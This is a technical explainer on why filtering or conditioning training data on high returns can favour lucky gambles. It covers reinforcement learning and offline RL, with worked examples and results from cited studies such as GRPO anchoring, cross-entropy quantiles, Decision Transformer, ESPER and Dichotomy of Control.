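Zhou tested the account by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, running each training method three times. A second method, *base anchoring*, samples eight answers to each question from the original model. If all eight are wrong, training keeps the model close to its original behavior on that question instead of applying GRPO.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
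|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The overall drop in pass@256 under GRPO is small, about the size of the variation between runs. The drop was much larger on what Zhou calls boundary questions, which the original model answered correctly in less than 10% of attempts but had more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. On these questions, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points under GRPO and rose by about 2 with anchoring. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because Zhou's tables list 654 lost boundary questions but only 201 lost questions overall, and these can't both be plain totals. In a single run, stopping GRPO after 300 of its 1,000 updates gave the same pass@1 as full training and a pass@256 of 70.2%, so most of the later updates may have reduced coverage without improving single answers.

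On an easier benchmark, where the original model already solved 96.2% of questions within 256 attempts, GRPO caused no such loss. Zhou didn't test filtered cloning either, but predicts that it would have the same problem. The prediction is plausible, since a filter that finds no correct answers to a question adds nothing to the training set for that question.

### Expert iteration with a search

Expert iteration originally didn't depend on the outcome of a single attempt. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", chooses moves quickly, while a tree search, the "expert", analyzes the same positions much more slowly. In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate positions, the search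 analyzes them, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the search. The new apprentice then guides the next search toward promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

The search runs 10,000 simulated games from a position before it recommends a move. Each simulation first follows moves that have done well so far or have been tried only a few times, then finishes with random play. The search adds the result to the running average of every move along the explored part of the path. The apprentice learns to match the fraction of simulations that began with each move.

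A bad move can win one simulation because the random play after it goes well by luck. But as the search tries the move again from the same position, the move's average result falls, and most later simulations try other moves. For a move that wins half the time, the result of one game differs from the true rate by 50 percentage points, while the average of 100 independent games has a typical error of 5 points. The result of the game that the position came from does not affect which move the apprentice imitates. In a later version, Anthony and colleagues did use game results to train a network that predicts the winner from a position. They estimated that avoiding severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent samples, so they used games between apprentices, which take little compute to play.

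The search also protects against the permanent losses that drift causes. It tries every move at least once, so the apprentice never learns to give any move zero probability. And because the apprentice learns how the simulations were distributed across all the moves, two moves of similar strength can both keep substantial probability. A network trained this way predicted the search's top choice about as well as a network trained only on that choice, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger, equivalent to scoring about 57% against the other network.

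Guidance from a trained network improved the search much more than extra computation did. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, while doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3% of games when both used 10,000 iterations per move.

All this requires a simulator that can return to the same position thousands of times. Hex has exact rules and takes little compute to simulate. A recorded drive on a public road shows only one continuation from each situation, and nobody can return to those situations to see what else might have happened.

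### The same name for a simpler loop

Language-model researchers also call repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning "expert iteration", even though it has no tree search. STaR, which keeps a model's explanations when they lead to the right answer, is one example. The expert here is the same model with more attempts and a checker. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one correct answer 96% of the time, so this expert can be far stronger than the model with a single attempt.

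It doesn't average over continuations, though, and a single pass is enough to keep an answer. The loop is repeated success conditioning, with the same risk of losing rare good answers when samples are small. The evidence from Hex doesn't show how well this version works.

### Theorem proving

Formal theorem proving is close to an ideal case for the simpler loop. A model writes candidate proofs in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant (such as Lean) checks each step, and the model trains on the proofs that pass. Apart from bugs in the checker, an accepted proof does prove the formal statement, though a person may have written a statement that doesn't capture the intended theorem. The rules of the language fix the effect of every step, so the same proof passes every time. A proof is therefore safe to copy even if the model stumbled on it in its ten-thousandth random attempt.

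Developers can also store every accepted proof permanently. If the policy drifts away from an approach, later training on the stored proofs can bring it back. But stored proofs can't help with theorems the model has never proved, and a round of G attempts still misses a rare proof with probability (1 − w)ᴳ.

Luck matters again when the model has to prove new theorems. An accepted proof may include steps that contribute nothing, and cloning copies them too. A step may also work because of a peculiarity of one theorem but fail on most others. Each theorem is a single trial of how useful a step is in general. With many different theorems, widely useful steps appear in more of the accepted proofs, and this kind of luck averages out, as it does over many drives.

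## Why score cut-offs favor gambles

A formal proof either passes the checker or fails, but many other tasks produce a score. Engineers often filter scored attempts with a cut-off, such as keeping every game above 1,000 points or the best tenth of all attempts. An action that usually does badly but occasionally does extremely well can clear a high cut-off more often than one that is reliably good. Cloning then makes the unreliable action more common, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

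### One example, four filters

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions. The safe action always scores 0.6. The gamble scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3. The policy's average score is therefore 0.45. On average, 100 attempts produce 50 scores of 0.6, 15 scores of 1 and 35 scores of 0.

| Filter | What remains of the 100 attempts | Share of safe action | New average |
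|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 safe, 50 gambles | 50% | 0.45 |
| Weight each attempt by its return | total weight of 30 for safe, 15 for gambles | 67% | 0.50 |
| Keep returns above 0.5 | 50 safe, 15 gambles | 77% | 0.53 |
| Keep returns above 0.8 | 15 gambles | 0% | 0.30 |

Weighting by return, as in reward-weighted regression, changes each action's share in proportion to its average return. A score cut-off instead changes it in proportion to the action's chance of meeting the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, those chances are 100% for the safe action and 30% for the gamble, so the filter still favors the better action, and more strongly than weighting by return would. At 0.8, the chances are 0% and 30%, so only gambles survive. Every surviving attempt earned 1, but a model that copies them earns 0.30 on average, less than the original policy earned.

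### Exponential weights

Many methods avoid a hard cut-off by weighting each attempt by exp(return/β). The smaller the temperature β, the more strongly the weights favor high returns. Russo notes that a large fraction of reinforcement learning algorithms use exponential weights. Some apply the exponential to the return of each attempt, and others to an estimate of Q, the action's expected return. When outcomes are random, these two approaches can lead to opposite choices.

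With single returns, the safe action's average weight is exp(0.6/β) and the gamble's is 0.3 × exp(1/β) + 0.7. With Q, the weights are exp(0.6/β) and exp(0.3/β).

| β | Safe share using single returns | New average | Safe share using Q | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.46 | 57% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.46 | 65% | 0.49 |
| 0.38 | 50% | 0.45 | 69% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 0.39 | 82% | 0.55 |
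| 0.1 | 6% | 0.32 | 95% | 0.59 |

With single returns, the preference switches from the safe action to the gamble when β falls below about 0.38. No value of β raises the safe action's share above 55%, so plain return weighting always does better in this example. With Q, a smaller β only strengthens the preference for the safe action.

Exponential weighting favors gambles because, when returns vary, the average of their exponentials is higher than the exponential of their average. At β = 0.2, a return of 1 has a weight of about 148, the safe action's return of 0.6 has a weight of 20, and a return of zero has a weight of 1. A gamble that wins three times in ten therefore has an average weight of about 45, more than twice that of the safe action. Its seven losses do little to offset the wins because no weight can fall below zero. Exponentiating Q avoids this because Q is already an average of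 the returns.

The size of the distortion is easier to see in units of return. The sure payoff that would receive the same average weight as an uncertain one is

β × log(average of exp(return/β))

For the gamble, the formula gives 0.42 at β = 1, 0.76 at β = 0.2 and 0.88 at β = 0.1, although the true average is 0.3. If returns are normal with mean μ and variance σ², it gives μ + σ²/(2β). *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) derives the case β = 1, in which an action receives a bonus of half its variance. The bonus has no upper limit, so even an action with a very low mean can win if its variance is high enough. The exponential transformation that Peters and Schaal used can change which policy is best in the same way.

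Exponentiating Q requires an estimate of Q, which a single attempt can't provide. Some methods train a second network, a *critic*, to predict returns. De Vries and colleagues point out that methods without a critic can't fall back on these predictions.

### Keeping a top fraction optimizes a quantile

The *cross-entropy method* is a search procedure that relies on a cut-off. It draws a batch of candidate solutions from a probability distribution, scores them, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, refits the distribution to those and repeats. If a solution gets the same score every time, a high score is good evidence that it is worth keeping. But Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that with noisy scores, the procedure optimizes a quantile rather than the expected score. An example of a quantile is the 90th percentile,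 the score that only a tenth of a solution's results exceed.

In the example with the safe action and the gamble, suppose each round keeps the top 20% of attempts. Of the first 100 attempts, the filter keeps all 15 winning gambles and only 5 safe attempts, so the gamble's share rises to 75%. In the next round, winning gambles make up 22.5% of all attempts, so they fill the whole top 20% and the policy never chooses the safe action again.

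If each round keeps the top 40% instead, the first round keeps 15 winning gambles and 25 safe attempts. The gamble's share falls to 37.5% and keeps shrinking by a quarter each round. Its share grows only if the cut-off keeps less than 30% of attempts, which is the gamble's chance of winning. The safe action scores 0.6 at every percentile, while the gamble scores 1 at its 80th percentile and 0 at its 60th, so keeping the top 20% favors the gamble and keeping the top 40% favors the safe action.

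The same reasoning applies to any choice between single actions with ample data. Suppose the filter keeps the top-scoring fraction ρ of all attempts. An action gains share when more than ρ of its own attempts meet the cut-off. For each action, consider the lowest score among its own best fraction ρ of attempts. The cut-off for the whole pool can't be higher than the largest of these scores, so the action with that score always has at least ρ of its attempts meet the cut-off. That action eventually takes over, regardless of its other results.

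Goschin and colleagues also proposed a variant, Proportional CE, that optimizes the expected value. It weights each solution in proportion to its score instead of dropping those below a cut-off. In the example, this is ordinary return weighting, and repeated rounds lead to the safe action. In their experiments on noisy versions of established test environments, Proportional CE could replace the original method and find better solutions.

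*Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2018) gives a harsher example. One decision always earns 1, and the other earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of zero. With 100 samples and a top-10% rule, about 25 samples earn 2, so they fill all ten places and the procedure settles on the second decision.

Dambreville also measured the loss on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 100 decisions, 100 states of the world, and a random payoff between 0 and 1 for every combination. The ordinary top-10% rule reached 93.9% of the best possible average payoff, and return weighting reached 99.1%. Choosing a decision at random would reach roughly 85%, so the top-10% rule missed a large part of the available improvement. It still did better than random choice, probably because no decision was much riskier than the others.

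A third method reached 99% by estimating each decision's average payoff over 100 states of the world before applying the top-10% rule. So a cut-off on averages is much safer than a cut-off on single results. In the example with payoffs of 0.6 and 1, the average of ten gambles exceeds 0.6 only about 1% of the time, so a top-10% rule applied to these averages would keep mostly safe actions.

### Why a moderate cut-off can help

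The cut-off at 0.5 did better than return weighting, even though return weighting matches the goal exactly. Russo explains this by treating a cut-off as a *proxy*, a success test that stands in for the real objective. The comparison is with a faithful test, which keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its return and has the same effect as return weighting. At any state, with the old policy controlling later decisions,

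gain from proxy / gain from faithful test = √(I_proxy / I) × correlation

Here, I is the action-influence under the faithful test, and I_proxy is the action-influence under the cut-off. The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, is between the actions' true advantages and their advantages under the cut-off. A cut-off therefore helps when it separates the actions more sharply than the faithful test does and still ranks them in roughly the right order.

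| Selection | Action-influence | Alignment | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by return | 0.11 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Keep returns above 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 | +0.08 |
| Keep returns above 0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.15 |

With only two actions, alignment has to be 1 or −1, so the change from help to harm is sudden. The cut-off at 0.8 has the greatest action-influence and changes the policy most, but in the wrong direction. Measuring how far a policy has moved therefore can't show whether a cut-off is too high, because that distance tracks improvement on the test, which here differs from improvement on the goal.

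Russo also gives an example with 100 actions, or arms. Ninety-nine of them have an average reward of 0.5, with individual rewards clustered near 0 and 1. The other arm averages 0.9, and its rewards stay close to that average. The original policy pulls every arm equally often and earns 0.504 on average.

Return weighting raises the average only to about 0.507. With a cut-off of 0.8, the special arm passes 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical ordinary arm, and the average rises to about 0.512, more than twice the improvement from return weighting. With a cut-off of 0.99, the special arm passes only 1.5% of the time, while the ordinary arms, whose results are more extreme, pass about 7% of the time, and the average falls to about 0.501. The cut-off starts to do harm at about 0.97, well above the special arm's average reward, so a wide range of cut-offs can help in this case.

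### Ranking attempts in small batches

Some filters rank attempts against one another instead of using a fixed score. Follow the Winners, a method from de Vries and colleagues, stores recent attempts, draws random batches of C of them, and trains the policy on the best K in each batch. The filter is more selective when K is small relative to C.

In the example with the safe action and the gamble, keeping the better of two attempts raises the average return from 0.45 to 0.48. Keeping the best of four leaves it almost unchanged at 0.45, and keeping the best of eight lowers it to 0.38. Over repeated rounds with ample data, the best-of-two rule leads to a policy that always plays safe, the best-of-four rule to one that gambles about 45% of the time, and the best-of-eight rule to one that always gambles.

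Unlike exponential weighting, a ranking filter has a limited preference for risk, because it counts whether an attempt beat the others but not by how much. De Vries and colleagues work out the size of the preference for normally distributed returns. In slightly rearranged form, the filter treats an action with mean μ and variance σ² approximately as if it had a certain return of

t + (μ − t) × k / √(σ² + k²)

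where t is the typical score needed to make the cut in a batch and k measures how much that score varies between batches. An action with no noise counts at its true mean. As the noise grows, the formula moves the action's apparent value toward t, so an action below t gets a bonus and an action above t gets a penalty. Neither can be larger than the distance between μ and t. A demanding filter has a high t, so most actions are below it and benefit from being noisy.

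The same analysis applies to two common ways of training language models. GRPO is risk-neutral because it compares returns with their group average, without any curve or cut-off. DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better answer in each pair, has the same preference for risk as the best-of-two rule.

De Vries and colleagues tested these predictions on a choice between a good arm with a mean reward of 10 and a bad arm with a mean of zero and much more variable rewards. GRPO stayed with the good arm as the noise increased, but only if the researchers used smaller training steps. DPO and Follow the Winners both drifted toward choosing at random, and DPO did so at lower noise levels. A version of Follow the Winners with exponential weights switched to the bad arm fastest.

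Risk neutrality can also cause problems. In a second test, where a few rewards were enormous, the risk-neutral method, GRPO, became unstable and failed to find the best arm. The ranking methods remained stable because they count an enormous reward the same as any other win. But ignoring the size of rewards can also be a mistake. If the gamble's reward in the running example were 1,000 instead of 1, the gamble would be by far the better action, yet a ranking filter would treat it exactly as before.

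The researchers then trained language models with the method. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked places, they compared it with GRPO and with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a critic. Keeping the best one or two of every five attempts worked about as well as either. Keeping three of five did worse, and the success rate peaked at around 40% before collapsing.

That collapse came from a filter that was too lenient. Puzzle attempts in this experiment essentially succeed or fail, so when a batch has fewer than three successes, the filter fills the remaining places with failures, which the model then imitates. At a success rate of 40%, about 68% of batches would have too few successes, and failures would make up 37% of the kept attempts. Without the filter, failures would make up 60%, so they don't fully explain the decline. De Vries and colleagues attribute the decline to a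 finite-sample effect that larger batches and a larger store would reduce.

On Search-R1, a test of answering questions with a search tool, a model trained on the best of every four attempts answered 35.5% correctly, compared with published figures of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. Those figures came from an earlier study, so the comparison is better evidence that the method is competitive than that it is superior. Neither language-model experiment included a gamble that could score well but did poorly on average. De Vries and colleagues consider their method less suitable for environments with a lot of unavoidable randomness.

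### When every attempt carries the same risk

An extreme cut-off can fail even if no action is riskier than another. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) model performance in each period as skill plus noise, with skill unrelated to risk-taking. They find that as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall.

Raising a score cut-off can make passing it weaker evidence of skill. In an invented example, half the players have a skill of 2 and half have a skill of 1. A player's score normally equals their skill, but one player in 20, regardless of skill, gets a lucky bonus of 10 points. With a cut-off of 1.5, all the skilled players pass and only 5% of the others do, so about 95% of those who pass are skilled. With a cut-off of 5, only players who got the bonus pass, and half of them are skilled, the same as in the whole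 group.

The highest scores here depend only on who had a windfall, so copying the players who achieved them works no better than copying players at random. Copying those who cleared the moderate cut-off would have been useful. Unlike the gamble, though, the extreme cut-off doesn't favor less skilled players, so it doesn't make the imitator worse than the original group.

### Choosing a cut-off

For a filter that keeps single attempts, a cut-off is moderate if good actions clear it regularly, and extreme if even the best action clears it only with luck. You can't tell which kind it is from the percentage of attempts that pass. If a policy takes a reliably excellent action a tenth of the time, keeping the top 10% can pick out exactly that action. In the safe-or-gamble example, the same rule keeps only gambles.

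Engineers can check for luck by repeating some of the kept attempts, making the same choices from the same starting point, and comparing the new scores with the cut-off. In the example, repeating the attempts that cleared 0.8 would give an average of only 0.30, while repeating those that cleared 0.5 would give 0.53. If engineers can't repeat attempts, they can get similar evidence from the dropped ones, provided they haven't deleted them, because these include the times when the same actions went badly.

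A high cut-off is much less dangerous when the environment involves no chance and the scoring is consistent, because the same choices then earn the same score every time. Even then, keeping the top 1% of 1,000 attempts leaves only ten examples, so few that drift can eliminate good options.

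## Conditioning on a high return in offline reinforcement learning

Return conditioning trains on all the attempts, good and bad, and lets the user choose a target return after training. With a score cut-off, the standard is set before training and every attempt below it is discarded. But a very high target has the same problem as a very high cut-off, because the attempts that reached it may have needed luck.

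The approach is common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and can't make new ones, usually because doing so would be expensive or dangerous. Without new attempts, the system can't go through the repeated rounds that gradually remove gambles from a policy, so any gambles left after the first round remain.

### Control as prediction

Many offline methods estimate Q and then choose actions with high estimates. Training a neural network to estimate Q is often unstable, while predicting recorded actions is ordinary supervised learning. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) sought to use supervised learning even when the demonstrations are mediocre. They reasoned that a run with a return of 40 is a good example of how to get a return of 40, so every run can serve as a training example if the model also receives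 its return as input.

Their method is online. In each round it picks a target, runs the policy, labels every step with the return that followed, trains on the labeled steps and raises the targets. A second variant, which worked better, labels each step with an estimate of the advantage, calculated as the observed return minus an estimate of V. Subtracting V removes the effect of a favorable start, but the label still includes luck after the action because the return comes from a single run.

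*Upside-down reinforcement learning*, the subject of *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), appeared at about the same time. Its model receives a command, such as a return to reach and a number of steps to reach it in. Decision Transformer then applied the idea to offline data, using a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It predicts each action from the recent states, actions and *returns-to-go*. A return-to-go is the total reward from one step to the end of the attempt. Using the trained model takes four steps:

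1. The user chooses a target return for the whole attempt.
2. The model predicts an action from the target, the current state and the recent history, and the system carries it out.
3. The system subtracts the reward it received from the target.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the attempt ends.

The transformer may not matter much. *RvS* (2021) describes this whole family of methods in one framework and conditions on a goal or on the average reward per step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the small, plain network in *RvS* matches Decision Transformer on most of the simulated walking and running tasks in a standard benchmark.

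Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model learns from unlimited data. If the user asks for a return of g, the model's policy is

π(a|s, g) = π0(a|s) × P(g|s, a) / P(g|s)

where P(g|s, a) is the probability that the return is g after action a. This is the formula for success conditioning, with "the return was exactly g" as the test of success.

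A good choice of g can work very well. In the earlier example, the model chooses between a safe action that always scores 0.6 and a gamble that scores 1 three times in ten. Setting g to 0.6 produces a model that always takes the safe action, which none of the cut-offs achieved in one round, but setting g to 1 produces the same all-gamble policy as the cut-off at 0.8.

### The gambling example

Paster and colleagues constructed a case in which conditioning on even a modest return fails. The recorded player chose each of three actions a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. The first gamble pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The second gamble averages −5 and never pays exactly 1.

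Suppose there are 600 recorded attempts, 200 for each action. All 200 safe attempts earned 1, and so did 100 attempts at the first gamble. A model that has learned these frequencies responds to a target of 1 by playing safe two-thirds of the time and taking the first gamble one-third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would only make the estimate of one-third more precise. The model would still gamble, even though the safe action always delivers the requested return.

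Setting a higher target return makes the result worse. If the second gamble offers the biggest prize in the data, every attempt that won that prize took the gamble, so a model conditioned on the highest return always takes it and averages −5. The random player in the data averaged −2.17. A target of 1 does 2 points better than that, while the highest target does almost 3 points worse.

In tasks with several steps, subtracting each reward from the target can make the problem worse. A player who aims for a total of 1 and loses 6 on the first bet has a remaining target of 7. If only lucky bets earned that much, the model responds to bad luck by taking bigger risks.

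### Which targets a model can meet reliably

Paster and colleagues call a target *consistently achievable* if the model meets it on every attempt. They prove that this happens only under a strict condition. Knowing that an attempt met the target must reveal nothing extra about the environment's chance events:

P(next state | history, target met) = P(next state | history)

Here the history includes the latest action. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the recorded action frequencies exactly and that its memory covers the whole attempt.

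The proof compares an attempt's probability when the model acts with its probability among the recorded attempts that met the target. Each is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. The model copies its action probabilities from those recorded attempts, so if the environment probabilities among them are the ordinary ones, the two products are equal. The model then produces the same mix of attempts as the recorded ones that met the target, so it always meets the target too. Conversely, if every attempt the model makes meets the target, learning that an attempt did so adds no information and can't change the probability of any chance event.

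In the gambling example, a return of 1 fails this condition because a player who took the first gamble could get that return only by winning. "The player chose the safe action" meets the condition because it describes only what the player did.

Failing the condition doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. Arrival at the destination also fails it, since a fast driver who arrived can't have met a truck behind the bend, but conditioning on arrival still makes the driving more careful. When the condition fails, the user can no longer be sure of getting the return they asked for.

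### ESPER: asking for an average

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of a single attempt with the average return of similar attempts. It works in three phases.

1. A network sorts the attempts into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the player's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network to predict the next state. The second network meanwhile learns to make the best predictions it can from the cluster and the history. A cluster such as "attempts in which the gamble won" would give away the next state, so the training discourages it.
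2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned model trains as before, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, the ideal clusters are the three actions. Their average returns are 1, −2.5 and −5, so a user who asks for a return of 1 always gets the safe action. If the environment involves no chance, the second network can predict the next state without the cluster, so every attempt can have its own cluster and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine data sets of simulated walking and running, ESPER mostly scored about the same as Decision Transformer.

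The researchers tested ESPER on three tasks that do involve chance. The first was the gambling example, with data from 100,000 random steps. The second was Connect Four, against an opponent that plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that played only that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. The third was a shortened version of the sliding-tile game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and a player wins by making a 128 tile. The data mixed games by a trained expert with random play. The comparison included Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns deliberately low estimates of Q and uses them to pick actions.

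| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are average returns at the best target for each method, and the maximum in every task is 1. Decision Transformer's gambling result is close to the calculated −0.17, given its standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs.

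The Connect Four figure of 0.80 for Decision Transformer is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper reports that the return-conditioned model's best average return was 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher either way, but whether Decision Transformer beat CQL depends on which figure is right.

In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps didn't help the return-conditioned model, while ESPER came closer to its targets. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain the shortfall. Neither does favoring risky play, because the only outcomes here are wins and losses. The more likely cause is that one round of filtering only partly improves a policy. ESPER's models could win from 30% to 80% of games, depending on the target. If half the recorded games came from a player who wins 30% of the time and half from one who wins 80%, the weaker player would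 still supply 27% of the wins. Return conditioning mixes the two players' winning games, while ESPER labels the players by their average results and lets the user ask for the better one.

ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well. It also trains two networks against each other, and this training is sensitive to settings. Many different clusterings can fit the same data, and some lead to worse policies than others.

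### Dichotomy of Control

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) pursues the same goal but conditions its model on a code z instead of a return. The code is a list of numbers that summarizes the next stretch of an attempt. Training makes z useful for predicting actions, but z must carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the latest action already provide (zero conditional mutual information).

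The system uses two more networks to choose a code. One learns which codes occur from a given starting state, and the other learns V(z), the average return of the attempts with code z. To act, the system draws many codes, picks the one with the highest V(z) and follows the policy for it. Yang and colleagues prove that this policy's expected return equals V(z) if the data reflect the real environment and the networks fit perfectly. In their opening example, one action leads to a return of 100 once in a hundred attempts, and another always gives a return of 10. The highest target for Decision Transformer is 100, which only the first action can produce. Dichotomy of Control compares the average returns, 1 and 10, and chooses the second action.

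They object that ESPER's second network predicts only states, so luck that shows up only in the reward can get into the clusters. They also object that ESPER still conditions on a number, the average return. Two quite different behaviors can have the same average return, and a model that is given only this number may blend them.

The remaining objection is to the theorem, whose first version covered models that are given only the current state. Yang and colleagues refuted that version with a task that involves no chance. A player chooses 0 or 1 twice, and one cluster contains the attempts 0-0 and 1-1. In this cluster, the player chooses 0 half of the time at each step. A model without access to its first choice therefore produces 0-1 or 1-0 half of the time, though neither is in the cluster. Paster and colleagues have since corrected the theorem by requiring memory, and they report that models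 without memory still work well in practice.

Yang and colleagues' first experiment was a choice between two arms. The better arm succeeded with probability 1 − p, but the recorded player chose it with probability only p. Return conditioning and filtered cloning both chose the two arms equally often for every p, as the formula predicts, while Dichotomy of Control almost always chose the better one.

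The second was FrozenLake, a small grid on which the player slips sideways at random. The data came from a trained player that took random actions 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. At 30%, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better, and at 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than cloning all the data. This fits the theory of action-influence. When most later actions are random, a single good action raises the chance of success only slightly, so successful attempts look much like the rest.

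In a third set of tests, on simulated robots with noise added to their movements or rewards, Dichotomy of Control generally did better than Decision Transformer. The gains were clearest on harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid. An older method, though sensitive to its settings, also generally did better than Decision Transformer. It limits how much information z carries about the future but doesn't separate actions from chance, so the separation can't account for all of the gains.

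### How little chance is little enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which return conditioning delivers roughly what the user asks for. Suppose that each step departs from its usual reward and next state with probability at most ε, that a fraction of at least α of recorded attempts from each starting state achieved the target, and that the system subtracts rewards from the target as it goes. If an attempt has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the target by at most

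ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If one step in a thousand has a surprising outcome, a tenth of attempts reached the target, and each attempt lasts ten steps, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. With a hundred steps, the bound is 120, which exceeds the possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. The bound allows any amount of randomness in the starting state.

The term 1/α explains why an environment with very little randomness can still cause a large loss. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, and another gives 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. With ε = 0.1, conditioning on a return of 1 makes the model always take the second action, so it gets 0.1 on average instead of 0.9. Reducing ε makes the environment more predictable but doesn't help, because a return of 1 also becomes rarer in the data and the ratio ε/α stays the same.

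Choosing a more modest target fixes that example, but it doesn't help in the two-armed test used by Yang and colleagues, where the only possible targets are success and failure. The good arm succeeds 90% of the time, and the player chose it 10% of the time. The bad arm succeeds 10% of the time, and the player chose it 90% of the time. Each arm therefore supplies half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success chooses each arm half the time and gets an average return of 0.5.

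Russo attributes the trouble with return conditioning to a mismatch between the test and the goal. That describes the first example but not the second, where the test is the goal and the filter raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, still short of 90%. Another round of filtering on fresh attempts would raise it to 82%, but an offline system can't collect them.

Return conditioning can also fail when the environment involves no chance. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first choice is between a good route that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad one that gives 0.5. At each step, the recorded player takes the rewarded action 10% of the time on the good route and 50% of the time on the bad one, and a wrong action ends the rewards. A total of 5 is then about a hundred times as common on the bad route, although it takes twice as many steps there. Only a total too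 high for the bad route indicates the good one, and in a task of 20 steps, fewer than one attempt in ten billion reaches such a total. The luck here is in the player's own choices, which could be repeated if such an attempt had been recorded. A method that estimates the value of individual steps needs data on each step, but not a whole attempt in which every action was right.

The researchers reproduced this with a simulated point that moves around a plane. The goal region gave a reward of 1 per step, and a ring around it gave a reward of -1 per step. The data came from random walks, which spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so attempts with a positive return were very rare. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to get a positive return. When the reward instead rose smoothly toward the goal, both methods did well.

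### Relabeled successes and repeated rounds

Even when new attempts are possible, repeated rounds of training may not solve the problem for systems that pursue several targets and label each attempt with whatever it happened to achieve, although they do solve it for reward-weighted regression.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that can be pictured as two buttons, red and blue, and a light that turns red or blue. Each button turns the light its own color 60% of the time. The system is asked for each color equally often.

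Suppose it starts with the best possible policy and always presses the matching button. In 100 attempts, it presses each button 50 times. The light turns red 30 times after the red button and 20 times after the blue one. After relabeling, all 50 count as examples of how to get red, so the new model presses the red button only 60% of the time when the target is red. Its success rate is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

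One round of training has reduced the success rate from 60% to 52%. The next round changes nothing, because the system still presses each button half of the time overall and so produces the same counts. Neither more rounds nor more data will recover the lost 8 points. If the buttons were 90% reliable, the system would settle at 82%, and if they were perfectly reliable, it would reach 100%.

The loss comes from the averaging step that Eysenbach and colleagues identified. Here it combines two perfect policies into one that presses each button half the time, and reweighting then raises the chance of pressing the correct button to only 60%. If the system collected data for red alone, there would be nothing to average. The odds of pressing the red button would grow by half in every round, and the success rate would approach 60%.

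Their correction keeps several targets but undoes the averaging. It trains a second model to predict actions without knowing the target. Dividing the first model's probability for an action by the second's gives that action's relative chance of success. The method then multiplies this ratio by the probability that the old policy for that target gave the action. With the buttons, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and multiplying them by the old probabilities of 1 and 0 leaves the perfect policy intact. In a navigation task where the system received one of two goals nine times as often as the other, ordinary relabeling learned a good route only to the frequent goal, while the corrected method learned good routes to both.

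A later and more reassuring analysis, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), proves that the repeated procedure comes close to the best policy if the environment is close enough to deterministic. The proof for unlimited rounds covers certain special cases and a version that mixes some random action into every update. It also assumes unlimited data and finitely many states. The paper also identifies non-deterministic environments in which a tiny change in the probabilities changes the results abruptly.

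They add that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented upside-down reinforcement learning, already knew of the limitation in 2019. His original paper proposed a different approach for environments that involve chance, such as using expected returns instead of actual ones. Later implementations still used actual returns in these environments, partly because many of the environments are almost deterministic.

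### Why the benchmarks hid the problem

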